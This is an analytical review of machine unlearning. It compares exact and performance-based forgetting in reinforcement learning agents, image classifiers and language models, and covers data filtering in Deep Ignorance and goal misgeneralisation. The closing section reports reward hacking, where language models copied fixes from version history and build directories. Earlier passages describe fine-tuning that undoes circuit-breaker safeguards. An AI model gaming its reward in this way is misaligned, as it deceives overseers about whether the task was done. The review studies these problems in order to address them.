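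Retraining without environment u can remove a behaviour peculiar to u only if the original agent was able to learn it, which requires the input to distinguish u from the other environments. In corridor ten, the red mark lets the original agent learn the shortcut of pushing the wall, while the retrained agent has no reason to try it. Without the mark, the start cell would look just like the start of any other corridor with its goal on the same side. Pushing the wall would be useless in most of those corridors, so even the original agent would walk. However, if two actions are about equally good in the other environments, u can determine which one the agent prefers, and dropping u could then change the agent's choice even if the inputs are identical.

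The inputs in u will often be new to the agent but partly familiar, like an unseen maze or a white background. Whether the behaviour survives then depends on which features the network relies on, and the definition of retraining alone can't tell us. The behaviour will probably survive if the remaining environments are many and varied, if they all reward it, and if the agent has practised from many starting points. It will probably disappear if the agent has memorised routes through a few levels, or relies on a cue that u lacks.

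If the original training held out some environments as a test set, a developer can roughly estimate the average leave-one-out effect before retraining by comparing the agent's scores on seen and unseen environments. This estimate is least reliable for an unusual environment. In Feldman and Zhang's experiments, the pictures that the networks memorised were mostly atypical or mislabelled, and a similarly atypical environment could have a large effect even if the average is close to zero.

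## Did retraining fail, or was it asked for the wrong thing?

A retrained agent can still do well in the removed environment. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what it means to forget an environment. Ye and colleagues define it as performing worse there, and acknowledge that this may depart from the usual standard, which compares a model with one retrained from scratch. Retraining failed by their criterion, *performance-based forgetting*, but it can't fail by the definition of exact unlearning, because the retrained agent is the standard.

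### Forgetting as doing badly

One argument for performance-based forgetting is that an owner who worries about burglars cares about what the agent can do. If the retrained agent finds the vault in building 7 as quickly as the old one, retraining has done little to protect the owner, even though the new agent learned how in other buildings. Ye and colleagues also point out that the meaning of forgetting already varies with the application. A developer who wants to remove a bias needs the model to stop predicting the biased labels, regardless of what a retrained model would predict.

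Their criterion is also easy to check, since anyone who can run the agent in the building can count its steps. Exact unlearning is defined in terms of a distribution over retrained models, which an outsider doesn't have. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) describes such definitions as generally not auditable and proposes a statistical test on the model's outputs instead.

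But how badly must the agent do? Formally, the team looks for a new policy π′ that minimises

‖Q_π′(s)‖∞

for states s in the removed environment, while keeping the estimates elsewhere close to the old ones. The double bars stand for the largest absolute value over the actions. Making it small pushes every estimate towards zero, which leaves the agent no reason to prefer one move to another, so it should wander. The team describes the aim as minimising reward, which is different. An agent that wanders may simply be ignorant, but one that reliably avoids the destination has to know where it is.

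The formula also sets no threshold. The "decremental" method, one of the team's two, fine-tunes the existing agent to lower its estimates in the removed environment. The agent got clearly worse in grid 1, where its average number of steps rose from 19.3 to 55.8. But a randomly moving agent could need several thousand steps, so the altered agent had kept much of its skill.

Ye and colleagues defend their definition by appealing to the common-sense idea that we find things quickly in a place we know well and slowly once we have forgotten it. The example supports exact unlearning at least as well. Someone who has forgotten a building is like a first-time visitor, who still knows what a corridor is. The person has lost only the advantage of familiarity, which is the leave-one-out effect. If the building is so simple that visitors find the exit as fast as residents do, a resident who forgets it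 will be no slower, and his speed won't show that he still remembers it.

### The retrained agent as the target

Other reinforcement learning researchers keep the usual standard. In *Selective Amnesia*, Yang, Li and Wang (2026) remove one item from what an agent observes. They require the altered agent to take the same actions as an agent trained from scratch without that item, and they score it by the share of test observations on which the two agree.

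In one of their tests, an agent has to fetch a key from the left end of a chain of six positions and then open a door at the right end. It observes its position and whether it has the key. The team removes position from the observations. An agent trained from scratch without it learns to go left until it has the key, then right. The altered agent does the same, for a perfect score of 1.0. It still completes the task, so by the performance criterion it would have forgotten nothing.

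The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. An agent that can see its position and has learned the best route makes those same moves, so the original agent would presumably also have scored 1.0. The team's test on CliffWalking, a grid with a penalised drop along one edge, is more informative. The removed observation indicated whether the agent had visited a waypoint, and agreement with the retrained policy averaged 85.76% over ten policies. This example shows how far the two standards can diverge, although removing an observation is not the same as removing an environment.

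*Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Arora, ICML 2026) sets a stricter condition for an agent that learns from many users. After a user asks for deletion, the agent's output must be indistinguishable from what it would have produced if that user had never interacted with it. Nguyen and Arora meet this condition with "ρ-TV-stable" algorithms, in which dropping one user changes the distribution of outputs by at most ρ. The change is measured in total variation (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event.

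If ρ is 0.01, the distributions with and without the user overlap by at least 99%. The existing output can usually be kept as a valid draw from the distribution without the user, so the developer only occasionally has to recompute. Nguyen and Arora put the expected computation at ρ√(ln T) times that of full retraining, where T is the number of episodes (attempts at the task). For a million episodes and ρ = 0.01, that is about 3.7%, ignoring constant factors. A smaller ρ may make the agent learn more slowly, because the bound on the reward it loses while learning includes a term proportional to 1/ρ. The result covers only agents that keep a table of states and actions, which excludes neural networks like those of Ye and colleagues.

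Exact unlearning can therefore leave an agent unchanged. This is common only when the agent hardly depended on the deleted user, so it isn't a loophole. On this view, the near-zero leave-one-out effect for grid 1 isn't a failure either.

### Which agent has never seen the environment?

Ye and colleagues still rely partly on the usual standard. They write that an effectively unlearned agent should resemble one "that has never seen" the removed environment. Their retrained agent has never seen that environment, yet it does well there. The phrase supports their conclusion only if it means an agent that has never seen any environment of that kind.

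The phrase comes up in their explanation of "forget quality", a measure they adapted from language models. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, invented 200 authors, wrote twenty questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned language models on them. An unlearning method then had to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. For each question about a removed author, the team calculated a *truth ratio*:

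average probability of the wrong answers ÷ probability of a paraphrased right answer

with each probability adjusted for the answer's length. They used a paraphrase because fine-tuning may have inflated the probability of the original wording. A model that knows the answer has a low ratio.

Next they compared the ratios from the unlearned model with those from a model that had never trained on the removed authors. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test draws a cumulative curve for each set of values and finds the widest vertical gap between them. Its p-value is the probability of a gap at least that wide if both sets came from the same distribution. A high p-value counts as good forgetting. The reference model here is unambiguous, and *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026), which uses the same measure, also describes it as retrained only on the retained data.

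Ye and colleagues apply the ratio to moves instead of answers. The correct move is the one that brings the agent closest to the target, and the other three are wrong. If an agent gives the correct move a probability of 0.97 and each wrong move 0.01, its ratio is 0.01/0.97, or about 0.01. An agent that moves randomly gives each move 0.25, so its ratio is 1. The team adds up the probabilities along a path before dividing, and uses the test to compare the unlearned agent with a "retained agent".

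They don't specify which agent this is, and they call both of their baselines "retained models". If it is the ordinary retrained agent, the original agent should already match it before any unlearning, because the two perform almost identically in grid 1. An agent altered to do badly there should match the retrained agent less, but they report that both of their methods raised forget quality.

The result makes more sense if the reference is the other baseline, an agent trained from fresh weights with its objective reversed in the removed environment. That agent does badly there, so other agents that do badly there should resemble it. But it has seen the removed environment, because the developer used data from that environment to train it to fail. If this agent was the reference, a high score means that another agent resembles one trained to fail.

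The test also has statistical problems. It assumes independent values, but each agent's values come from the first step of a path, then the first two, then the first three, so they overlap heavily. A high p-value also doesn't imply that two distributions are identical, although Ye and colleagues suggest it does. Even with twenty independent values from each agent, the curves could be about 0.4 apart at their widest before the test rejected equality at the usual 5% level. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that even in language models, forget quality depends heavily on whether the tester uses the original answers or paraphrases.

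The measure suited its original purpose because the authors in the data were fictitious. Maini and colleagues made up the data so that they would control the only source of the information. Nothing in the remaining data could show where an invented novelist was born, so the retrained model was not influenced by the removed data and had not learned the answers. In the grid world, the retrained model is not influenced by the removed data either, but it still learns the same skill from the other grids.

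### Does good performance reveal the floor plan?

Ye and colleagues also want, for privacy reasons, to prevent *environment inference*, in which an attacker works out an environment's layout by watching the agent act in it. The attack comes from *How You Act Tells a Lot* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2019). It starts with random maps and finds the best policy for each. It scores each map by how closely that policy matches the target agent's moves, then keeps the best maps, combines pairs of them, makes small random changes and repeats. On agents that had trained on a single floor plan until they mastered it, the attack recovered 95.83% of the plan on average.

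Ye and colleagues ran this search on a five-by-five grid, before and after applying the decremental method. It recovered 50% of the grid before (12 squares wrong) and 20% after (20 squares wrong). They caution that they meant the search to check their method, not to show what an adversary could do.

The meaning of these percentages depends on how many values each square can take. If a square can only be free or blocked, random guessing gets 50% right on average, so the attack on the original agent had recovered nothing. A map with 20% of its squares right would then reveal more than one with 50%, because swapping free and blocked on every square would make it 80% right. If each square has five equally likely values, guessing gets 20% right, and the fall from 50% to 20% is evidence of forgetting.

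The team reports the attack only for the decremental method, and the retrained agent's good performance doesn't show that it leaks the layout. Pan and colleagues suggest that agents that perform better may even leak less. In their first example, an agent kept following its old path after they removed every obstacle from the map, and they concluded that it had memorised the map instead of learning to navigate. They expect agents that generalise well to be harder to attack.

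The attack might still succeed on a retrained agent. If the agent goes round a wall in building 7, anyone watching can infer that the wall is there. Ye and colleagues are right that retraining doesn't prevent this and that making the agent wander might. But the agent would be revealing what it can currently sense, as any competent visitor would, and an owner can stop this by keeping it out of the building. To find out how much of the recovered information comes from training, the team could have attacked the original and retrained agents in the same grid and compared the recovery rates.

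Bogen and colleagues discuss a similar case with medical data. A developer retrains a language model without one person's records, but the model has learned from the records of similar people. When a user types in public facts about the person, the model correctly infers an illness. Bogen and colleagues suggest that retraining may be enough if the person's complaint was that the company had used the records without consent, provided that the remaining data and the prompt were obtained properly. Retraining is not enough if the complaint is about the inference itself, because the retrained model can still make it.

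Researchers also had a more direct way to test whether particular data had been used. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an attack for inferring whether recorded paths were in an agent's training data. Ye and colleagues rejected such tests because the tests target single samples and the environment's owner can't say which samples to check. However, the 2021 attack can also be used on many paths together, and it works better that way. The developer could run it, since Ye and colleagues assume that the developer either has access to the environment or keeps stored samples labelled by environment.

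### Whether failure gives the secret away

The decremental method made the agent much slower in grid 1 but only slightly changed its performance in the other nineteen grids, where it still did well. An attacker who could test the agent in all twenty would quickly find the grid that someone had asked to remove.

Pan and colleagues describe an attack that could exploit this systematically. The attacker trains agents in each of a list of candidate environments and records how every agent performs in all of them. The attacker then trains a classifier to predict a new agent's training environment from its scores. A classifier trained on agents that have undergone unlearning could instead detect which environment the developer removed.

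The recommendation study by Ye and colleagues has the same pattern. Accuracy for the removed user fell from 92.07% to 68.63% with one method and 64.41% with the other, while the average for the remaining users stayed above 90%. Ye and colleagues treat the fall as better privacy. Lower accuracy may conceal the user's tastes, but it could also reveal that the user asked for deletion. The results don't include a retrained recommender, whose accuracy for that user might also have fallen.

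The team considers whether an attacker could reconstruct an environment from an agent's bad behaviour. They reply that both methods make the agent's actions partly random, so its moves don't consistently point to the lowest reward. Their second method, which retrains the agent in an altered version of the environment, also hides the real effects of its actions. These measures may make a layout harder to reconstruct, but an attacker could still tell which layout the developer removed, because random behaviour in one grid out of twenty also stands out.

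They also didn't test the reply against an attacker who knows about the unlearning. The genetic search looks for a map on which the agent's moves would be good, so it should do poorly when the agent has learned to make bad moves. An informed attacker would look for a map on which those moves are bad.

To do badly in building 7 and well elsewhere, the agent has to respond differently to something in building 7, so its weights have to contain information about the building. An agent retrained without the building has no such information. Bogen and colleagues describe the same problem with *output suppression*, their term for stopping a model from producing certain content, as opposed to removing data from its training. For example, a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman. By their distinction, performance-based forgetting is a kind of suppression, and it can require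 the developer to keep or collect the data that the owner wanted deleted.

### Judging the procedure instead of the agent

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that inspecting a finished model can't show whether it has unlearned something. Each training step usually adjusts the weights by an average over a small batch of examples. Different batches can have nearly the same average, so a developer can often replace a batch that contains the disputed example with one that doesn't and get almost the same adjustment. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*. If forging works at every step where the example occurs, the same final weights could have come from training with or without the example.

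They compare the model to a Lego castle built with blocks borrowed from friends. One friend wants a block back, and the builder hands over an identical spare that came from someone else. The castle hasn't changed, so we can't tell whether the builder returned the friend's block by looking at it. We have to ask how the castle was built.

Deep Q-learning also averages over batches. If grids 2 to 20 contain steps much like those in grid 1, their batches may produce much the same adjustments, which would help explain why leaving out grid 1 changed so little. In that case, an agent's performance in grid 1, good or bad, also couldn't prove whether it trained there. Ye and colleagues cite Thudi and colleagues' conclusion that only the learning and unlearning algorithms can define unlearning, but still define it by the agent's performance.

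The argument also creates a problem for supporters of exact unlearning. A dishonest developer could forge the training log as well as the explanation of the weights, keep the old model, and claim to have retrained it. Thudi and colleagues therefore conclude that even retraining needs an outside audit, and suggest cryptographic methods of proving that a computation took place. For an honest developer who did retrain, this makes the removal harder to prove but doesn't affect whether it worked.

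### Which definition suits which request

For an owner who objects to the use of private data, exact unlearning is the better definition, and the right way to check it is with evidence about the training procedure. Poor performance in building 7 is neither necessary nor sufficient for exact unlearning. But some privacy complaints are about what a system reveals, whatever its source, and these call for suppression. For example, Bogen and colleagues recount that the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2019 that Google should remove certain links from search results in the member states, without necessarily deleting the underlying data.

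If the owner wants the agent to be unable to find the vault, performance-based forgetting is closer to the request. The developer should state how poor the performance must be, compare it with that of a randomly moving agent, and test whether a little practice brings the skill back. The developer should also consider what happens if someone uses the agent in the building anyway. In an aircraft-landing task, Ye and colleagues found that their two methods tripled the number of collisions with obstacles. It might be safer for the agent to refuse to operate in the building than to operate badly there.

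Neither definition suits a disposition, such as the habit of cutting through private offices. An agent can need thousands of steps in building 7 and still cut through an office on every attempt, and a retrained agent may have learned the habit elsewhere. The developer needs to measure how often the agent enters an office when another route is available, in building 7, in the remaining buildings and in new ones.

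## Does leaving data out of a classifier or language model remove what the data taught?

An image classifier seems to forget far more easily than Ye and colleagues' agents. If a developer removes every aeroplane picture from the training data and retrains, the new network may label an aeroplane as a bird or a ship but never as an aeroplane, so its accuracy on aeroplanes is zero. Much of this difference comes from the form of the output. An agent has the same four moves in every grid, so practice in one grid can teach it which move to make in another. A classifier has a separate output for each class, and if no training picture is labelled "aeroplane", training only pushes that output down. The network may still be able to distinguish aeroplanes from everything else, even though it can't label them.

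### Can a retrained classifier tell the missing class apart?

Researchers test this with a *linear probe*. They freeze the network, replace its final layer and train the new layer on the frozen features, using labelled pictures of every class, including the aeroplanes left out of the original training. The new layer can only add up weighted features, so it does well on aeroplanes only if the features already separate them from the other classes.

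Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove in *Erased, but Not Gone* that a network's outputs alone can't show whether leaving data out has removed what the data taught. Let h be the vector of features for a picture and W the matrix of weights in the final layer, so that the outputs are Wh. If the network has more features than classes, there is always a nonzero vector z for which Wz = 0. Adding z to the features of every aeroplane picture changes no output, because W(h + z) = Wh, but a probe that puts weight on z will respond to the change.

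They ran the probe on ResNet-18, a standard image network, using CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The table gives the percentage of aeroplanes that each network labelled correctly, first with its own final layer and then with the probe. The last three rows cover methods that alter the existing network.

| Network | Own final layer | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65 | 98.20 |
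| Retrained without aeroplanes | 0.00 | 45.14 |
| Altered by SCRUB | 0.00 | 46.02 |
| Altered by SSD | 0.00 | 70.24 |
| Altered by POUR-P | 0.00 | 83.38 |

Guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time, so the probe's advantage over guessing is about two fifths as large with the retrained network's features as with the original's. Yong and colleagues emphasise the loss and conclude that retraining no longer keeps aeroplanes linearly separable. But 45% is high for a network that had supposedly trained on no aeroplanes.

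Some of the retrained network's probe score may come from earlier training. The CIFAR-10 networks, including the retrained ones, started from weights already trained on CIFAR-100, so the team didn't retrain entirely from scratch. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with a hundred other classes, including rockets but not aeroplanes. The team also reports no probe of an untrained network, which would probably beat 10% too, since even random features carry some information about a picture. The probe itself trained on thousands of labelled aeroplanes, so its score measures how easily someone could teach the network the class, which is more than the network could do unaided.

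A second measurement, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), shows more clearly what retraining changed. It scores from 0 to 1 how similar two networks' features are for the same pictures. The team retrained ten networks with different random seeds, then compared the original and another retrained network with them. On aeroplanes, the retrained network averaged 0.800 and the original only 0.580. On the other nine classes they averaged 0.926 and 0.916, so the original was about as close to the retrained networks as they were to each other. The leave-one-out effect on the features was therefore almost confined to aeroplanes.

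The difference was also almost entirely confined to the last of the network's four stages. In the first three, the original had a similarity score of about 0.9 with a retrained network, even on aeroplanes. The network could learn what those stages compute without pictures of aeroplanes, though the shared CIFAR-100 weights must account for part of the similarity.

Yong and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks on just five aeroplanes. After 44 to 48 passes over the training pictures, seven of the ten retrained networks recognised at least 90% of new aeroplanes, but their accuracy on the other classes had fallen to between 36% and 58%. This is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because a network that labelled every picture "aeroplane" would pass the same test. The network altered by SCRUB apparently came close to doing that, since it reached 90% within five passes and got every picture of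 the other classes wrong. The network altered by SSD needed 25 to 35 passes and still got about 80% of the other pictures right, so retraining removed more than SSD did on this test too.

In a dataset of ten classes as different as ships and frogs, few classes resemble aeroplanes. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, removed between 100 and 300 classes at a time from ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes and about 1.28 million pictures. Like Yong and colleagues, they used a retrained network as the reference. When they removed 100 random classes, every approximate method produced a network whose features were more similar to those of the original network than to those of the retrained one.

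Kim and colleagues object to choosing which classes to remove at random, because the remaining classes can preserve much the same features. ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog, and a network retrained without beagles still learns about muzzles and fur from the others. Its features may hardly differ from the original network's, so comparing them could barely distinguish successful unlearning from doing nothing. The two corridors with the same shortcut had the same problem, since removing either one alone changed nothing. Kim and colleagues propose removing all the classes that most resemble those in some later task, then testing the features on that task.

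### Facts that no document states

A developer can find every picture labelled "aeroplane", but a fact in text is harder to find because it may follow from many documents that never state it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models learn such facts during training.

In one of their five tasks, they gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337". They then generated statements giving each city's distance and direction from 500 known cities. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that a model couldn't succeed by noticing a near neighbour. The team added random noise of up to 200 kilometres to each distance and rounded the result to the nearest hundred. With several wordings of each question, this made 5,045 examples per city, none of which gave its real name or country.

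One distance places the city somewhere on a circle around a known city. A second circle usually crosses the first at two points, and a third shows which one is right. Each distance is noisy, but across 500 of them the errors largely cancel out, so the examples together locate the city closely even though no single example does.

The team fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, a commercial model from OpenAI, each with its own set of code names. They then asked which city each code name stood for, without putting any distances in the prompt or letting the models write out their reasoning. On average, the models named the right city 56% of the time. In another test, the models chose a local dish from five options, four of them from neighbouring countries, and gave the right dish an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for a blind guess.

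The models failed to name the hidden city in 44% of their answers, even though these were easy cases. When Treutlein and colleagues used Ankara as a hidden city, the models mistook it for Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby places in Turkey. The researchers attribute this to a bias towards famous cities from the models' original training, and chose large, well-known cities to avoid it. Results on the other tasks were also uneven. In one, the models had to identify which two arithmetical functions had produced the data, and they did poorly, though still better than the baseline.

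The models appear to have inferred the cities during training. A GPT-3.5 model without this fine-tuning did no better than the baseline when given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt.

These models date from 2023 and early 2024. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the team compared them, so the failure rates are a poor guide to newer models.

The experiment also differs from retraining from scratch. The models had already learned where the world's cities are and what people eat there, and the researchers then added a concentrated set of clues. In ordinary training text, the clues to a censored fact would be rarer and mixed with irrelevant material. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to infer anything dangerous this way. But a search of these examples for "City 50337 is Paris" would have found nothing to remove, so the result does show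 that a developer can delete every statement of a fact and still leave data that implies it.

### Can a model rebuild a capability from harmless parts?

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that after a developer removes a dangerous capability, a model may rebuild it from the harmless knowledge it still has. They distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capabilities, which come from combining many pieces of knowledge, perhaps from different fields. In one of their examples, a model reconstructs security exploits from basic programming concepts.

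They expect removal to become harder as the target becomes less tied to particular training data. Individual examples should be easiest to remove, followed by general knowledge spread over many documents, and then capabilities that no identifiable set of examples taught. The navigation skill that Ye and colleagues studied would be among the hardest to remove.

Most of the methods they discuss alter an existing model, but the argument applies at least as well to retraining, which keeps all the harmless data by design.

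Barez and colleagues use reasoning and examples to argue that a model could rebuild a capability it has lost, but they report no experiment in which one does. They sometimes word the claim more strongly than this evidence supports, as when they refer to models' "inherent ability to reconstruct capabilities". The experiments they cite mostly show that a little fine-tuning quickly restores abilities that unlearning had only masked. A model retrained from scratch has no masked abilities to restore, so these experiments don't show that it would rebuild anything.

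### Training language models on filtered text

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch without data on biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. They were concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune. To measure the models' knowledge of this biology safely, they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions about related knowledge that is harmless in itself.

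Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, the team used a language model to extract specialised terms from papers on the topic, then flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The strong filter deleted all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A gentler filter ran a small classifier on the flagged documents and kept those classified as harmless. Even using the gentler filter throughout added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

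Always choosing the longest answer got 46% of the original questions right, so the team made two harder tests. For the first, it removed the multiple-choice questions that three other models all guessed correctly from the options alone. For the second, it presented each question without the options and checked which of the four answers the model gave the highest probability. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Random guessing would score about 25% on either test.

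| Training text | Multiple choice | Options hidden | General tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97 | 36.34 | 56.05 |
| Strong filter | 35.37 | 24.44 | 55.53 |
| Strong filter, gentler in the final phase | 33.99 | 26.77 | 57.88 |

Filtering removed nearly all of the model's advantage over guessing when the answer options were hidden, but at most half when they were visible. The difference may be due to test-taking skill, because a model that can compare four answers can often rule out an implausible one without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the same cause for a similar gap elsewhere in their results.

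The team also tried to improve on filtering by adding biology papers rewritten with false content. They expected this to suppress the knowledge further, but the filtered models' scores often went up. The team guesses that even incorrect biology text made the models familiar enough with the concepts to help them exploit the test. If so, part of a score on the topic can come from text that teaches no correct facts about it.

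The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 scientific papers on the topic. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, or about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as existing safeguards added after training. One of these safeguards, *circuit breaking*, fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal processing of the topic. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text soon undid it, while the same text left the filtered models' scores on the topic unchanged. This fits the earlier relearning experiments with story twists and Korean.

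This resistance is relative. Three hundred million tokens is less than 0.06% of what each model had trained on, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing power, since the WMDP data sets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

*Deep Ignorance* is evidence against the idea that a model will readily work out a missing topic from whatever text remains. The filtered models had trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of other text, yet they did no better than chance when the answer options were hidden. This doesn't refute Barez and colleagues, who are worried about much more capable systems that combine knowledge over many steps. The questions mostly tested knowledge of particular facts, and the models had to answer without any reasoning steps. The models were weak for their size,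 because the team stopped training once the unfiltered model reached about 50% on the public questions. The strong filter may also have removed some harmless material that a better model would have reasoned from, since it deleted one document in twelve, far more than the dangerous part.

### Supplying the information in the prompt

Filtering the training data doesn't stop a user from supplying the missing information in a prompt. To test whether filtered models could use such information, O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They gave the models each question with and without its abstract, and the filtered models did well when the abstract was included.

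Circuit breaking was more effective here because it made models worse at using the abstract. But none of the defences the team tried, separately or together, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the filtered models' success shows that they could still read, an ability that nearly every document in the training data teaches. O'Brien and colleagues observe that a person who can find the right passage could read it without the model's help. The test does not show whether a filtered model can combine scattered passages into something that none of them contains.

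Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that even exact unlearning can't stop a user from reintroducing the removed knowledge in a prompt. Suppose a model has learned that something with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and something big and striped that gallops is a zebra. If a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still needs the features "big" and "striped" for the zebra, so a user can define a tiger in the prompt and ask questions about tigers as before. To prevent this by unlearning alone, the developer would also have to remove those features, and the model would then do worse on zebras.

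A model trained without data about tigers can still represent a big striped cat, but it can't determine that such animals exist, or that English speakers call them tigers, until someone provides that information. Once it has the definition, it can apply everything it has learned about cats.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter a model's inputs and outputs. Their paper is a conceptual argument and reports no experiments. The results with the biology abstracts confirm the simplest case of that argument, where the prompt contains the answer. Those experiments didn't cover the more worrying case, where the user supplies only a definition and the model has to reason from it.

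### Which facts the remaining data determine

A fact that survives the removal of every statement of it has met two conditions. The remaining data determine it, at least roughly, and the model is able to work it out. Call the fact F and the remaining data R. On average, no model that has only R can answer correctly more often than a perfect reasoner who always picks the most probable answer:

average accuracy ≤ average of max P(F = f | R)

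where the maximum runs over the possible answers f, and P(F = f | R) is the probability of answer f given the remaining data. If R has no bearing on a question with four equally likely answers, the limit is 25%, and a larger model can't exceed it except by luck.

A telephone number is hard to infer from other data, as are the birthplaces of the novelists whom Maini and colleagues invented, so leaving these facts out mostly removes them. A chemist can estimate a compound's boiling point from those of similar compounds, so removing the published figure still leaves a good approximation. The product of 17 and 23 follows from arithmetic, so anyone who can multiply could still work it out if every page that mentions it were deleted.

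The distances left hardly any doubt about where the hidden cities were, so the highest possible score was close to 100%. GPT-3.5 scored 56%. The shortfall came from the model, so a better model could close the gap with the same data.

The chance-level scores in *Deep Ignorance* are harder to interpret. The filtered text may have contained nothing relevant to the answers, or it may have contained clues that a 6.9-billion-parameter model failed to use. If there were no clues, a larger model trained on the same text would also score 25%. If there were, a larger model would score higher, and filtering would protect less as models improved. O'Brien and colleagues recommend studying filtering at other model sizes, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

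A model doesn't need to infer a general skill, because it can learn it directly from the remaining data. Every document left after filtering still trains a language model to read, just as every remaining grid in Ye and colleagues' experiment rewarded going around obstacles. A classifier retrained without pictures of aeroplanes can't learn which output belongs to them, because nothing in a picture of a ship determines that. But it still learns features that help to distinguish ships from birds, and these may also help with aeroplanes. Leaving aside any traces of the removed data that a filter misses, retraining should be most reliable at removing arbitrary details and least reliable at removing skills that almost all the other data teach.

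Tendencies are harder to trace to particular training data. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other projects that trained language models on text filtered to remove toxic and other harmful content. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to manipulate with hostile prompts than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from one of the projects and found that filtering didn't consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning.

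*Deep Ignorance* suggests that precise scientific knowledge comes only from a small part of the training text, so a developer can remove its source, while a tendency such as toxicity doesn't depend on precise knowledge. For example, a model can be rude with words it learned from polite text. This is still a hypothesis, because the kind of behaviour was not the only difference between the experiments. The models in the projects that studied such tendencies also had fewer than 2 billion parameters and had been through safety training, unlike the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

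## Do unwanted habits return when the environment that taught them is dropped?

Ye and colleagues' retrained agents kept the ability to find a destination because every remaining environment rewarded it. But an agent can usually succeed without a particular habit. In building 7, for example, it can reach the vault through a private office or along the corridor, and a developer may want it to stop using the office without getting worse at finding the vault.

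We can calculate a leave-one-out effect for habits too. Let H(π, u) be the share of attempts in environment u in which an agent with policy π shows the habit. The effect of dropping u is then

H(full, u) − H(retrained, u).

A value near one means that agents trained in u have the habit and agents retrained without u do not. This can happen even if the two groups earn almost the same reward in u.

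The retrained agent's habits depend on the other nineteen buildings. If many of them also have offices on the shortest route, the agent should pick up the habit there. If they have no offices but have unlocked storerooms that make good shortcuts, the agent may learn to go through any open door that shortens its route, and would then cut through an office the first time it meets one. If they have no doors at all, training doesn't favour either route, and the agent's choice in building 7 depends on chance factors such as its random initial weights.

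The evidence for these three cases is mostly indirect. Much of it comes from work in which researchers added or changed a later stage of a released language model's training instead of retraining it from scratch.

### Skill can transfer when the goal does not

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes agents trained on a version of the video game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When tested with the coin in a random place, the agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The paper calls this *goal misgeneralisation*, which means that an agent acts competently in a new environment but pursues something other than what training was meant to reward.

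The agent was rewarded only for collecting the coin. But an agent that ran to the right-hand end collected it on every training level, so it earned as much as an agent that looked for the coin. The reward therefore favoured neither goal, and running right was apparently easier to learn.

The problem shrank greatly when the team put the coin in a random position in just 2% of the training levels, and larger shares helped more. The team didn't test removing environments, but they trained a separate agent for each share, so the results suggest what removal would do. If a developer trained an agent on the 2% mixture and then retrained from scratch without those levels, the new agent should dodge obstacles as well as before but run past the coin far more often, an unwanted habit caused by removing the levels.

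### When the remaining environments reward the habit

An environment can reward a habit without anyone intending it. In the game Keys and Chests, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was always worthwhile. In the test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and fetching them delayed the reward. Dropping one training level would probably not stop this habit, because all the others rewarded it too.

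Developers of language models have a similar problem with *reward hacking*, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is computed instead of doing the intended task. *Maco-RL* (2026), a project that trained language models on several kinds of task together, found in early experiments that its models copied existing solutions in two training environments and two sets of evaluation tasks. In one case, a model that was supposed to repair a program looked up the fix in the program's version history. In another, a model copied the required function from a leftover build directory. The developers removed the exposed copies and histories. If they had dropped only one of the two training environments, the other would still have rewarded looking for a ready-made answer. These observations of the models' behaviour don't show how much of the habit each environment taught.

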